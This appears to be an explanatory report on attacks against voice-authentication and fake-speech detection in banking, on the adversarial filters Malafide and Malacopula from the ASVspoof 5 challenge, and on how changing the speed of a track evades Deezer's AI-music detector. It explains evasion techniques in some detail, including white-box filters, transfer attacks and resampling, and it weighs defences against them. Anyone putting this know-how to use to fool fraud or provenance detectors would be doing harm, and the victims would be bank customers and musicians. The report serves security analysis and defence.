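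Microsoft also owned Nuance Gatekeeper, a voice-authentication product for call centres. According to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, Nuance had 80% to 90% of the market when Microsoft acquired it in 2022. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, a sales page from a competitor, lists the end of support as December 2025 for the cloud version and June 2026 for the on-premise version.

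But Microsoft's August notice, *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), set 15 September 2026 as the release date for a new voice-biometrics feature. Companies can combine the feature with one-time passwords and security questions. The one-time passwords are optional, so its security depends largely on how each company sets it up.

Google removed its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025, as Mitchell reports. Matt Smallman, a consultant interviewed for that article, gave mostly commercial reasons for the withdrawals. He said call-centre voice biometrics was a small market that needed a lot of hands-on work, and that Amazon and Google had never built the synthetic-speech detection that leading banks wanted. He also thought the growing risk of an embarrassing failure had made it easier for them to leave. Another consultant, Simon Marchand, told Biometric Update that Amazon "didn't know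 what it was doing" with voice biometrics. These withdrawals are therefore weaker evidence against voice authentication than they first appear.

Several operators have kept voice authentication. In February 2026, three years after Cox's test, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page still invited customers to enrol. The ombudsman's decision describes voice recognition as one way Halifax can verify customers. In September 2025, the ATO's *Voice authentication* still called the method reliable and secure, and Centrelink's voiceprint was still available in March 2026. Wells Fargo told reporters for KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login* that customers must combine its voice check with another form of verification.

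It is harder to tell which banks have dropped voice ID, because a bank can change its checks without announcing it. In the Halifax case, the ombudsman found nothing unreasonable in the bank's refusal to discuss its security systems with a customer.

### How layered authentication works

In layered authentication, a bank combines several checks and asks for more proof when a request could do more harm. A caller might need to pass only one or two checks to hear a balance, but would have to pass further checks to send a large sum to a new recipient.

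Without the caller noticing, a bank can check whether the call comes from the customer's registered number, as Santander did in the BBC test, and look for signs that the phone or the route of the call is unusual. A displayed number is fairly weak evidence because callers can falsify it. Smallman argues that phone companies could greatly improve security by giving businesses data that authenticates the device itself, which they mostly do not share.

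With app confirmation, the bank sends a request to an app that the customer has already linked to the account, and the customer unlocks the phone and approves the request. The app can prove that it holds a secret key stored on that phone. A cloned voice doesn't help produce that proof, but a thief with the unlocked phone may be able to produce it, and a fraudster may persuade the customer to press "approve".

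Codes sent by text or read out in a phone call are more widely available but weaker. NIST classes the use of the phone network to send them as "restricted", which means agencies that rely on it must warn users of the risks, offer an alternative and plan for its replacement. NIST also doesn't count any typed code as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can get the code from the customer and use it immediately. Amazon's suggested do-it-yourself replacement for Voice ID has both drawbacks.

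In a call-back, an employee ends the call and dials a number that the bank already holds. This works against a cloned voice because the fraudster does not control the second call. A number supplied during the suspicious call may lead back to the fraudster, so the employee must not use it. At Fideuram, a call to the chief executive on a known number could have exposed the fake message.

Transfer limits cap what a caller can send or delay payments to new recipients. They reduce the loss from a mistaken acceptance and give staff time to notice it, but they do not identify the caller. Fideuram recovered more than half of its money after spotting the fraud quickly. If the bank had held the transfers for a day, it might have had less to recover.

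### Why the second check must fail for different reasons

The benefit of another check depends on whether the fraudsters who pass the first are also likely to pass the second. The probability of passing both is

P(first and second) = P(first) × P(second, given first).

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters call a bank, each with a clone of a customer's voice, and the voice check accepts 60% of them. That is about the lowest rate at which the Waterloo team's speaker verifiers accepted plain clones. The other numbers in this example are invented.

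The bank could also require confirmation in its app. Suppose 5% of the fraudsters have stolen the customer's unlocked phone and can approve the request, and their cloned voices pass the voice check as often as other fraudsters' do. The two checks are then independent, so only 5% of the 600 callers who passed the voice check, or 30, would also pass the second.

The bank could instead buy a second speaker verifier. Used alone, this one also accepts 60% of the clones, but most clones that pass the first verifier also pass the second. If 90% do, adding the second verifier stops only 60 more fraudsters.

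| What the bank requires | Fraudsters who get in, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Voice check | 600 |
| Voice check and a second speaker verifier | 540 |
| Voice check and app confirmation | 30 |
| Voice check, app confirmation and a code texted to the same phone | 30 |
| Voice check or app confirmation, at the caller's choice | 620 |

The texted code stops no additional fraudsters because everyone who gets past the other two checks already has the phone. Adding it as a third check can look stronger on a list of security measures without giving any extra protection against these thieves.

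In the last row, the bank lets in anyone who passes any one of its checks. The 600 fraudsters with convincing clones get in by voice, and 20 of the other 400 get in with a stolen phone. Banks often offer voice ID as a replacement for another check, which may leave the account no safer. Lloyds, for example, tells customers that once they enrol they "won't need to remember extra security information".

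A check that is independent of the voice can still be easy to pass. Cox points out that data breaches, data brokers and people's own posts often make a date of birth easy to find. If nearly every fraudster knows it, asking for it stops hardly any of them. Face checks and behavioural checks, such as typing speed, rely on different signals, but PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate these as well. A fraudster with good imitation software might then defeat several checks at once.

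Every required check also turns away some real customers. If the voice check wrongly rejects 5% of them and app confirmation independently fails for 3%, nearly 8% will fail at least one. This is one reason to reserve the extra checks for risky requests.

### Should banks keep voice as one signal?

In their replies, Lloyds, Santander and Halifax all relied on comparing voice authentication with the security questions it replaced, which are weak. SSA's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) states that about 40% of fraud involving US Social Security direct deposits is associated with someone calling to change bank details. The agency concluded that asking identifying questions by phone was no longer enough. Smallman adds that scammers can trick customers into revealing what they know, which threatens passwords and security questions far more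 than biometrics.

A bank can also use voice without letting a voice match unlock an account. Amazon's system could compare callers with a watchlist of known fraudsters' voices, which might catch a repeat offender who used their own voice. Entersekt, which sells authentication products to banks, recommends treating voice as one signal within a wider set of checks, and its *Why banks can no longer trust voice biometric authentication alone* warns against using voice as the "final gate".

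The banks' reports of no known fraud are less persuasive. When a cloned voice succeeds, the bank's records show a customer passing the check, so staff would have to learn of the fraud some other way and then trace it to that call. Fraudsters may have preferred easier methods in 2023, as Lloyds suggested, but the bank could also have no known cases because it missed them.

OpenAI advised businesses in 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication. Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it was "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint. By then OpenAI had developed its own voice-cloning tool, which it was withholding from release. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told Vice that organisations should switch to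 multi-factor authentication as soon as possible.

A customer can't replace a cloned voice the way they can a stolen password, and a podcast or video may already contain enough of their speech to clone it. Cox thought in 2023 that most people were probably still better off with voice ID, because synthetic-voice fraud was rare and other kinds of fraud were common. He made an exception for public figures with plenty of clear audio online.

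The value of a voice check depends largely on the share of fraudsters who use clones. Suppose a check accepts 95% of real customers, 1% of impostors using their own voices and 60% of those using a clone. If no fraudsters use clones, a real customer is 95 times as likely to pass as a fraudster. If one in ten does, the check accepts 6.9% of fraudsters, and a real customer is about 14 times as likely to pass. If they all do, a real customer is only 1.6 times as likely to pass.

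In that last case, a pass is almost no evidence that the caller is the customer. A failed check is still some evidence of a clone, because the system rejects 40% of clones but only 5% of customers. Banks could therefore keep using failed checks as a reason to ask for more proof long after a pass stopped being a good reason to let someone in.

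## ASVspoof 5: adversarial attacks in a public test of fake-speech detectors

Any team can enter a fake-speech detector in the ASVspoof challenges, whereas the Waterloo researchers chose which detectors to attack. The ASVspoof organisers score all the entries on the same recordings. The fifth edition, in 2024, was the first to include adversarial attacks. One attack tripled the error rate of a well-known open-source detector. The best entries still caught nearly all the fake speech, but nobody had designed the attacks to fool those entries.

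### How the challenge works

The ASVspoof series grew out of a 2013 conference session on spoofing. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the first edition, in 2015, covered synthetic and converted speech, and the 2017 edition covered replayed recordings. Later editions added neural speech synthesis and the effects of compression and transmission.

Most recordings in earlier editions of ASVspoof came from about 100 speakers in studio conditions. For the fifth edition, the organisers used audiobook readings by almost 2,000 volunteers, who had recorded themselves at home with their own equipment. Specialists in speech synthesis then cloned these voices (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2025). Some tested their clones on substitute detectors and adjusted their programs until the detectors made more errors. The final test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 spoofed ones. The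 spoofed recordings came from 16 attack methods, seven of them adversarial, and none of the 16 appeared in the training data.

The organisers also removed giveaways from the test recordings. They trimmed the silences, which earlier detectors had relied on, and evened out volume and length. They left the training recordings unchanged, so teams had to make sure their detectors did not learn these cues.

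Track 1 tested countermeasures alone, while Track 2 tested complete systems that had to accept the right speaker and reject both impostors and spoofed speech. Each track had a closed condition, which restricted teams to specified training data, and an open condition, which also allowed foundation models (large networks already trained on huge amounts of unlabelled speech).

Earlier editions had ranked countermeasures by equal error rate. A real service has to set its threshold in advance, and the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm, so Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, switched to a cost:

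cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of spoofed speech accepted).

The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are spoofed and that accepting a spoofed recording does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one. These assumptions give the weight of 1.9, which is (1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a useful detector must have a cost below 1. For Track 2, the cost is 1.58 times the share of real customers rejected, plus 0.16 times the share of ordinary impostors accepted, plus 0.84 times the share of spoofed speech accepted.

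### Malafide and Malacopula

Both adversarial methods in the challenge are filters that an attacker applies to a finished clone. They come from EURECOM, a French research institute whose staff also helped organise ASVspoof.

Malafide attacks the countermeasure with a filter that strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and can add a slight echo, as a room does. Many earlier attacks computed a separate perturbation for every recording, and slight distortion could ruin it. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (*Malafide*, 2023) instead used white-box access to a countermeasure to compute one filter for each cloning program. The filter then worked on new recordings from the same program, fast enough for a live call.

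Malacopula targets the speaker verifier. It distorts the cloned speech in ways that a simple filter cannot, moving its embedding closer to the victim's voiceprint. The attacker has to prepare it for each combination of victim and cloning program. In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) found that it raised error rates on all three verifiers they tried, including two they had not used to compute the filter. But the speech sounded much worse, with an automatic estimate of quality falling from typical values of 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2 on a five-point scale. AASIST, an open-source countermeasure, was also better at detecting clones of nearly every type after Malacopula had altered them.

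The ASVspoof organisers tested both filters on their own baseline systems before looking at the entries. The table gives equal error rates, which for the verifier means the rate at which it confuses clones with the customer's real speech.

| Spoofed speech | Speaker verifier | AASIST | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech clone | 44.6% | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| The same, with Malafide | 34.3% | 50.0% | 57.6% |
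| The same, with both filters | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.3% |
| Converted voice | 10.0% | 21.0% | 29.8% |
| The same, with Malacopula | 29.3% | 19.5% | 29.8% |

A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. At 57.6%, RawNet2 tended to rate the altered clones as more genuine than real speech. Malafide also made the clone sound a little less like the victim, and adding Malacopula restored most of the lost similarity. An attacker who has to pass both checks therefore gains less than you would expect from the AASIST column alone.

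The organisers computed Malafide against AASIST, so the AASIST results are for a white-box attack. AASIST uses the same first layers as RawNet2, which may explain why the filter also worked so well against RawNet2. The Malacopula results are for a transfer attack, because the organisers computed that filter against a different verifier from the one tested.

Malafide can also make fake speech easier to detect. One of the cloning methods cuts up recordings of the victim and joins the pieces into new sentences. AASIST had an error rate of 78.9% on this speech, but only 30.7% on uncompressed audio after Malafide had altered it. The unaltered version is hard to detect because every piece of it is real human speech. MaryTTS, a more sophisticated program that uses the same older technique, was the hardest of all 16 methods for both AASIST and the speaker verifier.

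The filtered clones sound poor enough for software to detect. When Wang and colleagues used an automatic quality rating as a detector, its equal error rate was 43% on the text-to-speech clones and 9% after Malafide filtering. They suggest combining such ratings with ordinary countermeasures. However, neither filter was designed to keep the quality rating high, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to do that too.

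### How the entries did

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report the results of 53 teams.

| | Best baseline | Best closed entry | Best open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1, equal error rate | 29.12% | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Track 1, lowest cost | 0.711 | 0.244 | 0.075 |
| Track 2, lowest cost | 0.574 | 0.281 | 0.076 |

Malafide substantially raised the costs of the better entries in the closed condition. Malacopula had a smaller effect in Track 1 but raised the typical cost by more than 0.1 in Track 2, where fooling the verifier counts. In the open condition, adversarial speech was still somewhat harder to detect than ordinary spoofed speech, but the gap was much smaller. The hardest method to detect in that condition was YourTTS, a non-adversarial voice-cloning program that anyone can download.

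The best open entry in Track 1 missed 2.59% of spoofed recordings at its equal-error threshold. If the 16 spoofing methods were about equally common in the test, the seven adversarial ones produced about 44% of the spoofed recordings. The entry would then have missed at most about 6% of the adversarial recordings, even if every recording it missed was adversarial.

That is a good result against filters computed for AASIST, but a determined attacker would compute a filter for the detector in use. Panariello and colleagues had tried this on a detector built on a foundation model, and its equal error rate rose from 1.01% to 12.30%.

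The published costs are also optimistic because the organisers used the right answers to find each entry's best threshold, which a bank cannot do. They also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, −0.64, which suits scores expressed as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The best open entry's scores were between 0 and 1, all above that threshold, so it accepted every recording and its cost rose from 0.075 to 1. A simple conversion of the scores mostly fixed the problem, but a customer would have to know to do it. The third-placed entry had calibrated its scores, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138.

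Unfamiliar recordings raised error rates more than the adversarial filters had for the best entries. Four of the top five teams in the open condition agreed to run their detectors on samples from other collections. Their equal error rates were between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5, but between 16% and 27% on the 2019 challenge data and between 6.9% and 14.7% on clips of celebrities and politicians from social media. None of these other collections contained adversarial filters.

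### Do attacks carry over to other detectors?

Panariello and colleagues tested each Malafide filter on three detectors, using the 2019 data. The table shows the highest equal error rate they found for any filter size.

| Filter computed against | AASIST | RawNet2 | Foundation-model detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
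| Foundation-model detector | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

Every filter worked on RawNet2, whichever detector the researchers had used to compute it. The other two detectors performed badly only against filters made for them. This fits the Waterloo researchers' conclusion that transfer attacks often succeed because the target is fragile.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried to make attacks carry over more reliably from one detector to another. They trained a neural network to alter fake speech so that it fooled several substitute detectors at once, and used a speech-to-text model to keep the words intact. Training against several substitutes should make the network less likely to rely on the quirks of any one detector.

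| What the attacker knows | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 98% | 26% |
| The design but not the trained weights | 92% | 54% |
| Nothing about the inside (black-box) | 94% | 84% |

Even with this method, the black-box attack worsened the detectors' results by only ten percentage points. The effect on an unknown detector may be even smaller, because the paper lists one network, MS-ResNet, as both a substitute and a black-box target. Using three substitutes instead of two made little difference.

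*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), a study of fake singing, offers an explanation for weak transfer. Many transfer methods come from image recognition, where they stop an attack from depending too heavily on one substitute model. In singing, the evidence of synthesis is spread across pitch, timbre and timing. Even with these methods, an attack may push the audio in the direction that the substitute is most sensitive to, and an unfamiliar detector may readily reject the result.

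*FoeGlass* (2026) reports wider transfer with a different kind of attack, which searches for output from ordinary text-to-speech programs that a detector fails to catch. The researchers took the speech they found for each detector and tested it on all the others. In almost every pairing, it got past the second detector more often than speech generated without the search. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 did better against one synthesis program, VITS, because the challenge's training data included examples of it. Detectors seem to miss the same kinds of speech when their training data lack them, and an attacker can look for such speech without computing a perturbation.

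### Phone codecs and replay

A codec is a program that compresses sound for storage or transmission. The organisers put test recordings through eleven codec conditions, including simulated calls from phones and computers to a call centre.

Compression made ordinary fakes harder to detect but did little to weaken Malafide. AASIST's equal error rate on the text-to-speech clones rose from 8.3% without compression to 19.2% with it. With Malafide, the rate fell from 52.2% to 49.1%. Compression also raised the speaker verifier's equal error rate on ordinary impostors from 2.2% to 6.0%.

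Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network to rebuild the sound, was the hardest condition for the Track 1 entries, followed by codecs that cut the audio to telephone bandwidth. Neural codecs leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those left by a voice generator. If phone companies adopt them, a detector that looks for such traces will start flagging real customers as fake.

ASVspoof 5 did not test replay. In Track 2, the organisers assumed that the attacker feeds audio straight into the phone line, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. The results therefore don't show whether Malafide would still work if played through the tablet speaker that the BBC's reporter used.

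### Defences and what they cost

**Training on adversarial examples.** In ordinary training, developers adjust a detector's weights w to minimise its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. In adversarial training, they minimise the loss on the worst allowed change to each recording:

minimise over w the average of max loss(w, x + δ), with |δₜ| ≤ ε.

Adversarial training takes several steps to find the worst change to each recording. With ten steps, it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Farooq and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adversarial training generalised well, but they note that the study left out grey-box and black-box attacks.

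*SHIELD* (2025) puts fake speech through a network that produces attacks, then trains the detector to recognise the signatures these attacks leave. An attacker who knows about SHIELD could train a new network against the finished detector, so catching the attacks used in training would not show that the detector is secure.

ASVspoof teams could not train on Malafide or Malacopula because the organisers kept both for the final test. Many trained on randomly distorted audio instead, which takes much less computation because it requires no search for an effective filter. RawBoost, a popular program for adding such distortion, uses the same mathematical model of distortion as Malacopula. The challenge's filters were not designed to counter this training, so the results do not show how well it would work against an attacker whose filters were.

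A service can filter, compress or denoise a recording before classifying it, to try to destroy the perturbation. This takes little computation, and developers can add it to an existing detector. But cleaning can also destroy evidence of synthesis, as the Waterloo researchers found when they removed silences. The codec results also suggest that cleaning can remove this evidence. Developers could recover some of the lost accuracy by training the detector on cleaned audio.

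An attacker who knows about the cleaning can include it when computing the attack. The organisers did not include the codecs when computing Malafide, but the attack still worked on audio that had passed through them.

**Combining detectors.** Most of the leading ASVspoof entries average the scores of several detectors. The best open entry in Track 1 used six, and the same team used twelve countermeasures and a speaker verifier in Track 2. The highest-ranked single detector in the open condition of Track 1 came ninth, with an equal error rate of 5.56%. Running six large networks on every call takes roughly six times as much computation as running one.

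Averaging works best when the detectors make different mistakes. If an attack raises one of six scores by 0.6, the average rises by only 0.1, but if it raises all six by 0.6, the average rises by 0.6 too. Wang and colleagues warn that the leading designs are becoming alike, with most open entries built on one of two families of foundation model. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) suggests combining detectors that use the raw waveform with others that use spectrograms. The challenge did not include an attack on a whole combination of detectors, but Farooq and colleagues' method already trains against several at once.

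**Adding randomness.** Randomised smoothing, which takes the majority answer over many noisy copies of a recording, is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. No perturbation can then change that answer if its total size, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, is below

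σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the detector and the defence in full.

For audio, it covers very little. For a four-second recording with 64,000 samples, noise with σ = 0.01 (a clearly audible hiss on quiet speech) and p = 0.99, the limit on the total size of the change is 0.023. Spread evenly, that is about 0.00009 per sample, roughly a tenth of the 0.001 that was enough to defeat speaker-recognition systems in the tests Kamel and colleagues cite. A filter that altered typical speech by 1% would exceed the limit.

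The service would also need to test nearly 700 noisy copies, and get the same answer for every one, to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so if the detector already accepts a clone, smoothing does not correct the mistake.

### Commercial detectors in call centres

Pindrop published no false positive rate for its test on the Waterloo clones, and that rate matters a great deal when few calls are fake. Suppose a call centre gets 100,000 calls a day, 100 of them from cloned voices, and uses a detector with false positive and false negative rates of 2.59%, like the best ASVspoof entry. It would catch about 97 clones but also flag about 2,590 real customers, so fewer than one in 25 flagged calls would be fake.

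Pindrop helped sponsor the 2024 ASVspoof workshop, and one of its researchers, Hemlata Tak, co-wrote all three papers on the fifth challenge. But the result tables list teams by number and don't label any entry as Pindrop's, so the challenge is not an independent test of its product.

Two other vendors did publish descriptions of their entries. ID R&D, which makes the voice-authentication product IDVoice, came second in the open condition of Track 2, with a cost of 0.116. It was one of the companies that did not reply to the Waterloo researchers. Whispeak, a voice-biometrics company, came fourth in the open condition of Track 1, with an equal error rate of 4.16%. In the tests on other collections, Whispeak's detector had an error rate of 10.2% on the clips from social media and 16.7% on the 2019 data. The organisers calculated these error rates, so they are better evidence than a vendor's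 own figures. Still, a challenge entry can be slower and more elaborate than the product the company sells.

Pindrop and its competitors also sell risk scores that use more than the recording. Background noise and traces of the phone's codec are part of the audio, so an attacker can alter or imitate them. Malafide and Malacopula do not change the signals outside the audio: whether the phone network confirms the displayed number, which route the call took, whether the same device has called before, and what has recently happened on the account.

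ASVspoof distributes audio files without this outside information, so it cannot measure how much the extra signals help. A bank could measure this by arranging test calls, some with cloned voices and some from real customers on bad lines, and counting both kinds of error at the threshold it plans to use.

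## Deezer's AI-music detector and changes of speed

Unlike a cloned voice, which has to resemble one particular customer, an AI-made track only has to lack the traces that its generator leaves to escape detection. The French music-streaming service Deezer searches new uploads for such traces, and its researchers have published part of the method. The published detector made almost no mistakes on unaltered tracks, but it missed nearly every AI track that the experimenters had sped up or slowed down. A redesign from July 2026 fixes most of this weakness.

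### What Deezer does with a detection

Deezer has run its detector since January 2025. At that time, it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 10% of deliveries, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*. On 11 June 2026, Deezer (2026) reported 75,000 a day, or 44%. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports an average of nearly 90,000 a day in June 2026, with AI tracks making up more than half of uploads on peak days.

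A detected track normally stays on the service. Deezer labels its album as AI-generated and leaves the track out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 the company announced that it would also remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those nobody had streamed for six months. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, announced a switch that will let users hide AI music from search results, due before the end of 2026.

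Wendel also said Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026 and tagged more than 14 million albums. The track total is hard to reconcile with Deezer's other figures. The company counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and even 90,000 a day for the next eight months would add only about 22 million, for a total of about 35 million. The rest may come from scans of older music.

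AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of listening on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its catalogue. Bots probably play most of them, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all streams, so fake plays take money from other artists. Deezer excludes manipulated streams from royalties, whether or not the music is AI-generated. A fraudster who gets a track past the audio detector must still get past a separate check on the streams.

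The 1% to 3% figure is probably too low, because tracks the detector misses count as human-made. Deezer attributes the low share partly to its policy of not recommending AI-generated tracks. Bots do not account for all the listening. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

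Deezer has sold access to the detector since January 2026, and the music magazine Billboard uses it to identify AI tracks in its charts. A mistaken detection can therefore affect a musician beyond Deezer.

### Why generators leave peaks

Many AI music generators work in two stages. One network generates a compact sequence of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, turns that sequence into a waveform. The waveform has far more values per second than the compact sequence, so the decoder usually passes the sequence through several upsampling layers. Each layer multiplies the number of values per second by a fixed whole number called the stride.

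Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, showed why this stretching leaves peaks in the spectrum. An upsampling layer in effect inserts zeros between the values it receives, then smooths the result with a short learned filter. If a layer with a stride of 2 receives 5, 5, 5, 5, inserting the zeros gives 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. This lowers the average to 2.5 and adds an oscillation of ±2.5 around it. A filter that added each value to its neighbour would remove the oscillation completely. But a decoder learns its filters to make good music, and a short filter can't meet every requirement at once, so some of the oscillation usually remains.

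Signals inside a decoder are not constant, but their average is rarely zero. In a spectrum, a non-zero average appears as a tall peak at 0 hertz. A layer that receives f values per second and has a stride of k copies this peak to

0, f, 2f, 3f and so on, up to kf/2,

where kf/2 is the highest frequency that the layer's output can represent. If 1,000 values per second enter a layer with a stride of 8, then 8,000 leave it, and the copies fall at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz.

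The next layer copies all these peaks again. Encodec, the neural codec that ASVspoof entrants struggled with, has four upsampling layers with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Together they lengthen the signal by a factor of 320 and turn one peak into 161. In the version that produces 48,000 samples per second, the peaks are 150 hertz apart.

This calculation does not depend on the music or on what the network has learned. Afchar and colleagues tested this by training the same codec, DAC, four times: twice on one music collection with different random starting values, and once on each of two others. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, with slightly different heights. Removing them would therefore require changing the network's design, because more or better training music would not help.

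The mathematical argument covers simple networks, and the researchers relied on experiments for more complicated ones. They also found peaks in the output of Suno and Udio, two commercial generators, but could not compare them with the generators' designs, which are secret. In their comparison of detectors, Liu and colleagues made similar traces in open generators easier to see by taking a second Fourier transform, of the spectrum itself, which brings out regular ripples.

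### From peaks to a label

The published detector works in four steps:

1. It computes a spectrogram and averages it over time. Notes come and go, so they blur into a smooth slope, while the generator's peaks stay at the same frequencies and remain visible.
2. It traces a baseline along the lowest points of the averaged spectrum and subtracts it, which leaves only the peaks and other small bumps.
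3. It keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz. Melody dominates the lower frequencies, and MP3 compression removes much of what lies above.
4. It multiplies the height at each remaining frequency by a learned weight and adds up the results. Frequencies where a known generator leaves peaks get positive weights.

The detector is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, with about 10,000 weights. On music from commercial generators, it did about as well as SpecTTTra, a neural network with 20 million weights. It labelled 99.97% of human tracks correctly and detected every track from the versions of Suno and Udio it had trained on, as well as at least 99.9% of tracks from two older versions of Suno that were not in its training data.

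But it caught only 39.83% of tracks from an unfamiliar version of Udio, and the researchers suspect that Udio had changed its network's design between versions. SpecTTTra's developers reported 96% for that version, so Udio's output from that version must contain other traces that the simple detector doesn't use.

The detector recognises audio produced by a decoder, which is not quite the same as recognising AI-composed music. In their first experiment, the researchers made the "synthetic" tracks by passing human recordings through a neural codec. A detector trained this way will probably flag a real band's recording if someone has compressed it with such a codec, just as a fake-speech detector may flag a genuine caller.

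### Why a change of speed defeats it

Playing a recording 25% faster raises every frequency in it by 25%, as on a vinyl record at the wrong speed. The detector's weights stay at their original frequencies, so the peaks move away from the positive weights and the score drops. Software that changes the tempo while preserving the pitch leaves the peaks roughly where they were.

Suno v5, a recent version of the generator, leaves peaks near 8 and 11.2 kilohertz, among other frequencies. Speeding up a track by 25% moves these peaks as follows.

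| | Original | 25% faster | Change in kilohertz | Change in octaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower peak | 8 kHz | 10 kHz | +2.0 | +0.32 |
| Upper peak | 11.2 kHz | 14 kHz | +2.8 | +0.32 |
| Distance between them | 3.2 kHz, or 0.49 octaves | 4 kHz, or 0.49 octaves | +0.8 | 0 |

On an ordinary frequency axis the pattern stretches as well as moves. Sliding the detector's weights up by 2 kilohertz would match the lower peak but miss the upper one by 0.8. On a logarithmic axis, where each octave has the same width, the whole pattern moves without changing shape, because

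log 10 − log 8 = log 14 − log 11.2 = log 1.25.

The ratio of the two peaks is 1.4 before and after.

Afchar and colleagues had predicted that changes of speed or pitch would harm their detector, and had seen a similar failure before. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin trained a neural network that was 99.8% accurate on ordinary tracks. When they shifted the pitch of AI-made audio by up to two semitones, the network labelled nearly all of it as human, whereas a classifier guessing at random might have been right half the time. The researchers concluded that the network detected traces of particular decoders and labelled everything else as human. The same edits barely affected its results on real music, so in this case they caused it to miss AI-made music rather than wrongly flag human music.

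Changing a song's speed takes only free software and requires no knowledge of the detector or repeated queries to it. Fans speed up songs to make "nightcore" versions, and TikTok users do it to fit music to a video. A fraudster whose audience consists of bots can make larger speed changes than either group, because the result doesn't have to sound good to people.

Other companies' products have similar weaknesses. In *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) assembled 30,000 tracks, two-thirds of them AI-generated, and tested several detectors, including a commercial one from IRCAM Amplify. Resampling the audio to a lower rate, which removes its highest frequencies, was enough to change the label on a large share of the AI tracks.

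### The July 2026 redesign

When an edit causes detection errors, developers usually add edited examples to the training data. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, changed the detector's design instead. Four of the six authors are at École Centrale de Lyon, an engineering school, and two, including Afchar, are at Deezer.

Their detector also averages the spectrum and subtracts a baseline, but it first converts the frequency axis to a logarithmic one, with 1,920 steps per octave. A 25% increase in speed then moves the whole pattern up by about 618 steps. In place of weights tied to fixed frequencies, the detector has one learned filter, which acts as a template of the expected pattern. It slides the template along the spectrum, measures the match at every position, and keeps the best one:

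score = σ(max over k of z(k) + b), where z(k) = the sum over f of w(f) × x(f + k).

Here x is the spectrum after subtraction, w is the template, k is the shift and b is a constant learned in training. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

In a toy example with eight steps, the original pattern is 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 and the sped-up one is 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0. A detector with fixed weights of 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 scores the original 2 and the sped-up version 0. A detector that slides the template 1 0 0 1 along the pattern finds a match of 2 in both.

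The position of the best match also shows how much someone changed the speed. On Suno v5, this estimate was off by 0.0004 on average, so for a track at 1.25 times its original speed, the detector would typically report between 1.2496 and 1.2504. In training, the researchers used the known speed changes to penalise the detector for finding the match in the wrong place, as well as penalising it for giving the wrong label. This improved the results slightly.

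The main test used the first 30 seconds of 5,000 tracks from Suno v5 and 5,000 human tracks from a public collection. In the altered versions, the speed varied at random between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original.

| Trained on | Tested on | Old method, F1 | New method, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tracks | Unaltered tracks | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered tracks | Changed speed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Changed speed | Changed speed | 0.675 | 0.986 |
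| Changed speed | Unaltered tracks | 0.885 | 0.993 |

The old method's F1 of 0.008, together with the published precision, implies that it caught only about four in every 1,000 of the altered AI tracks.

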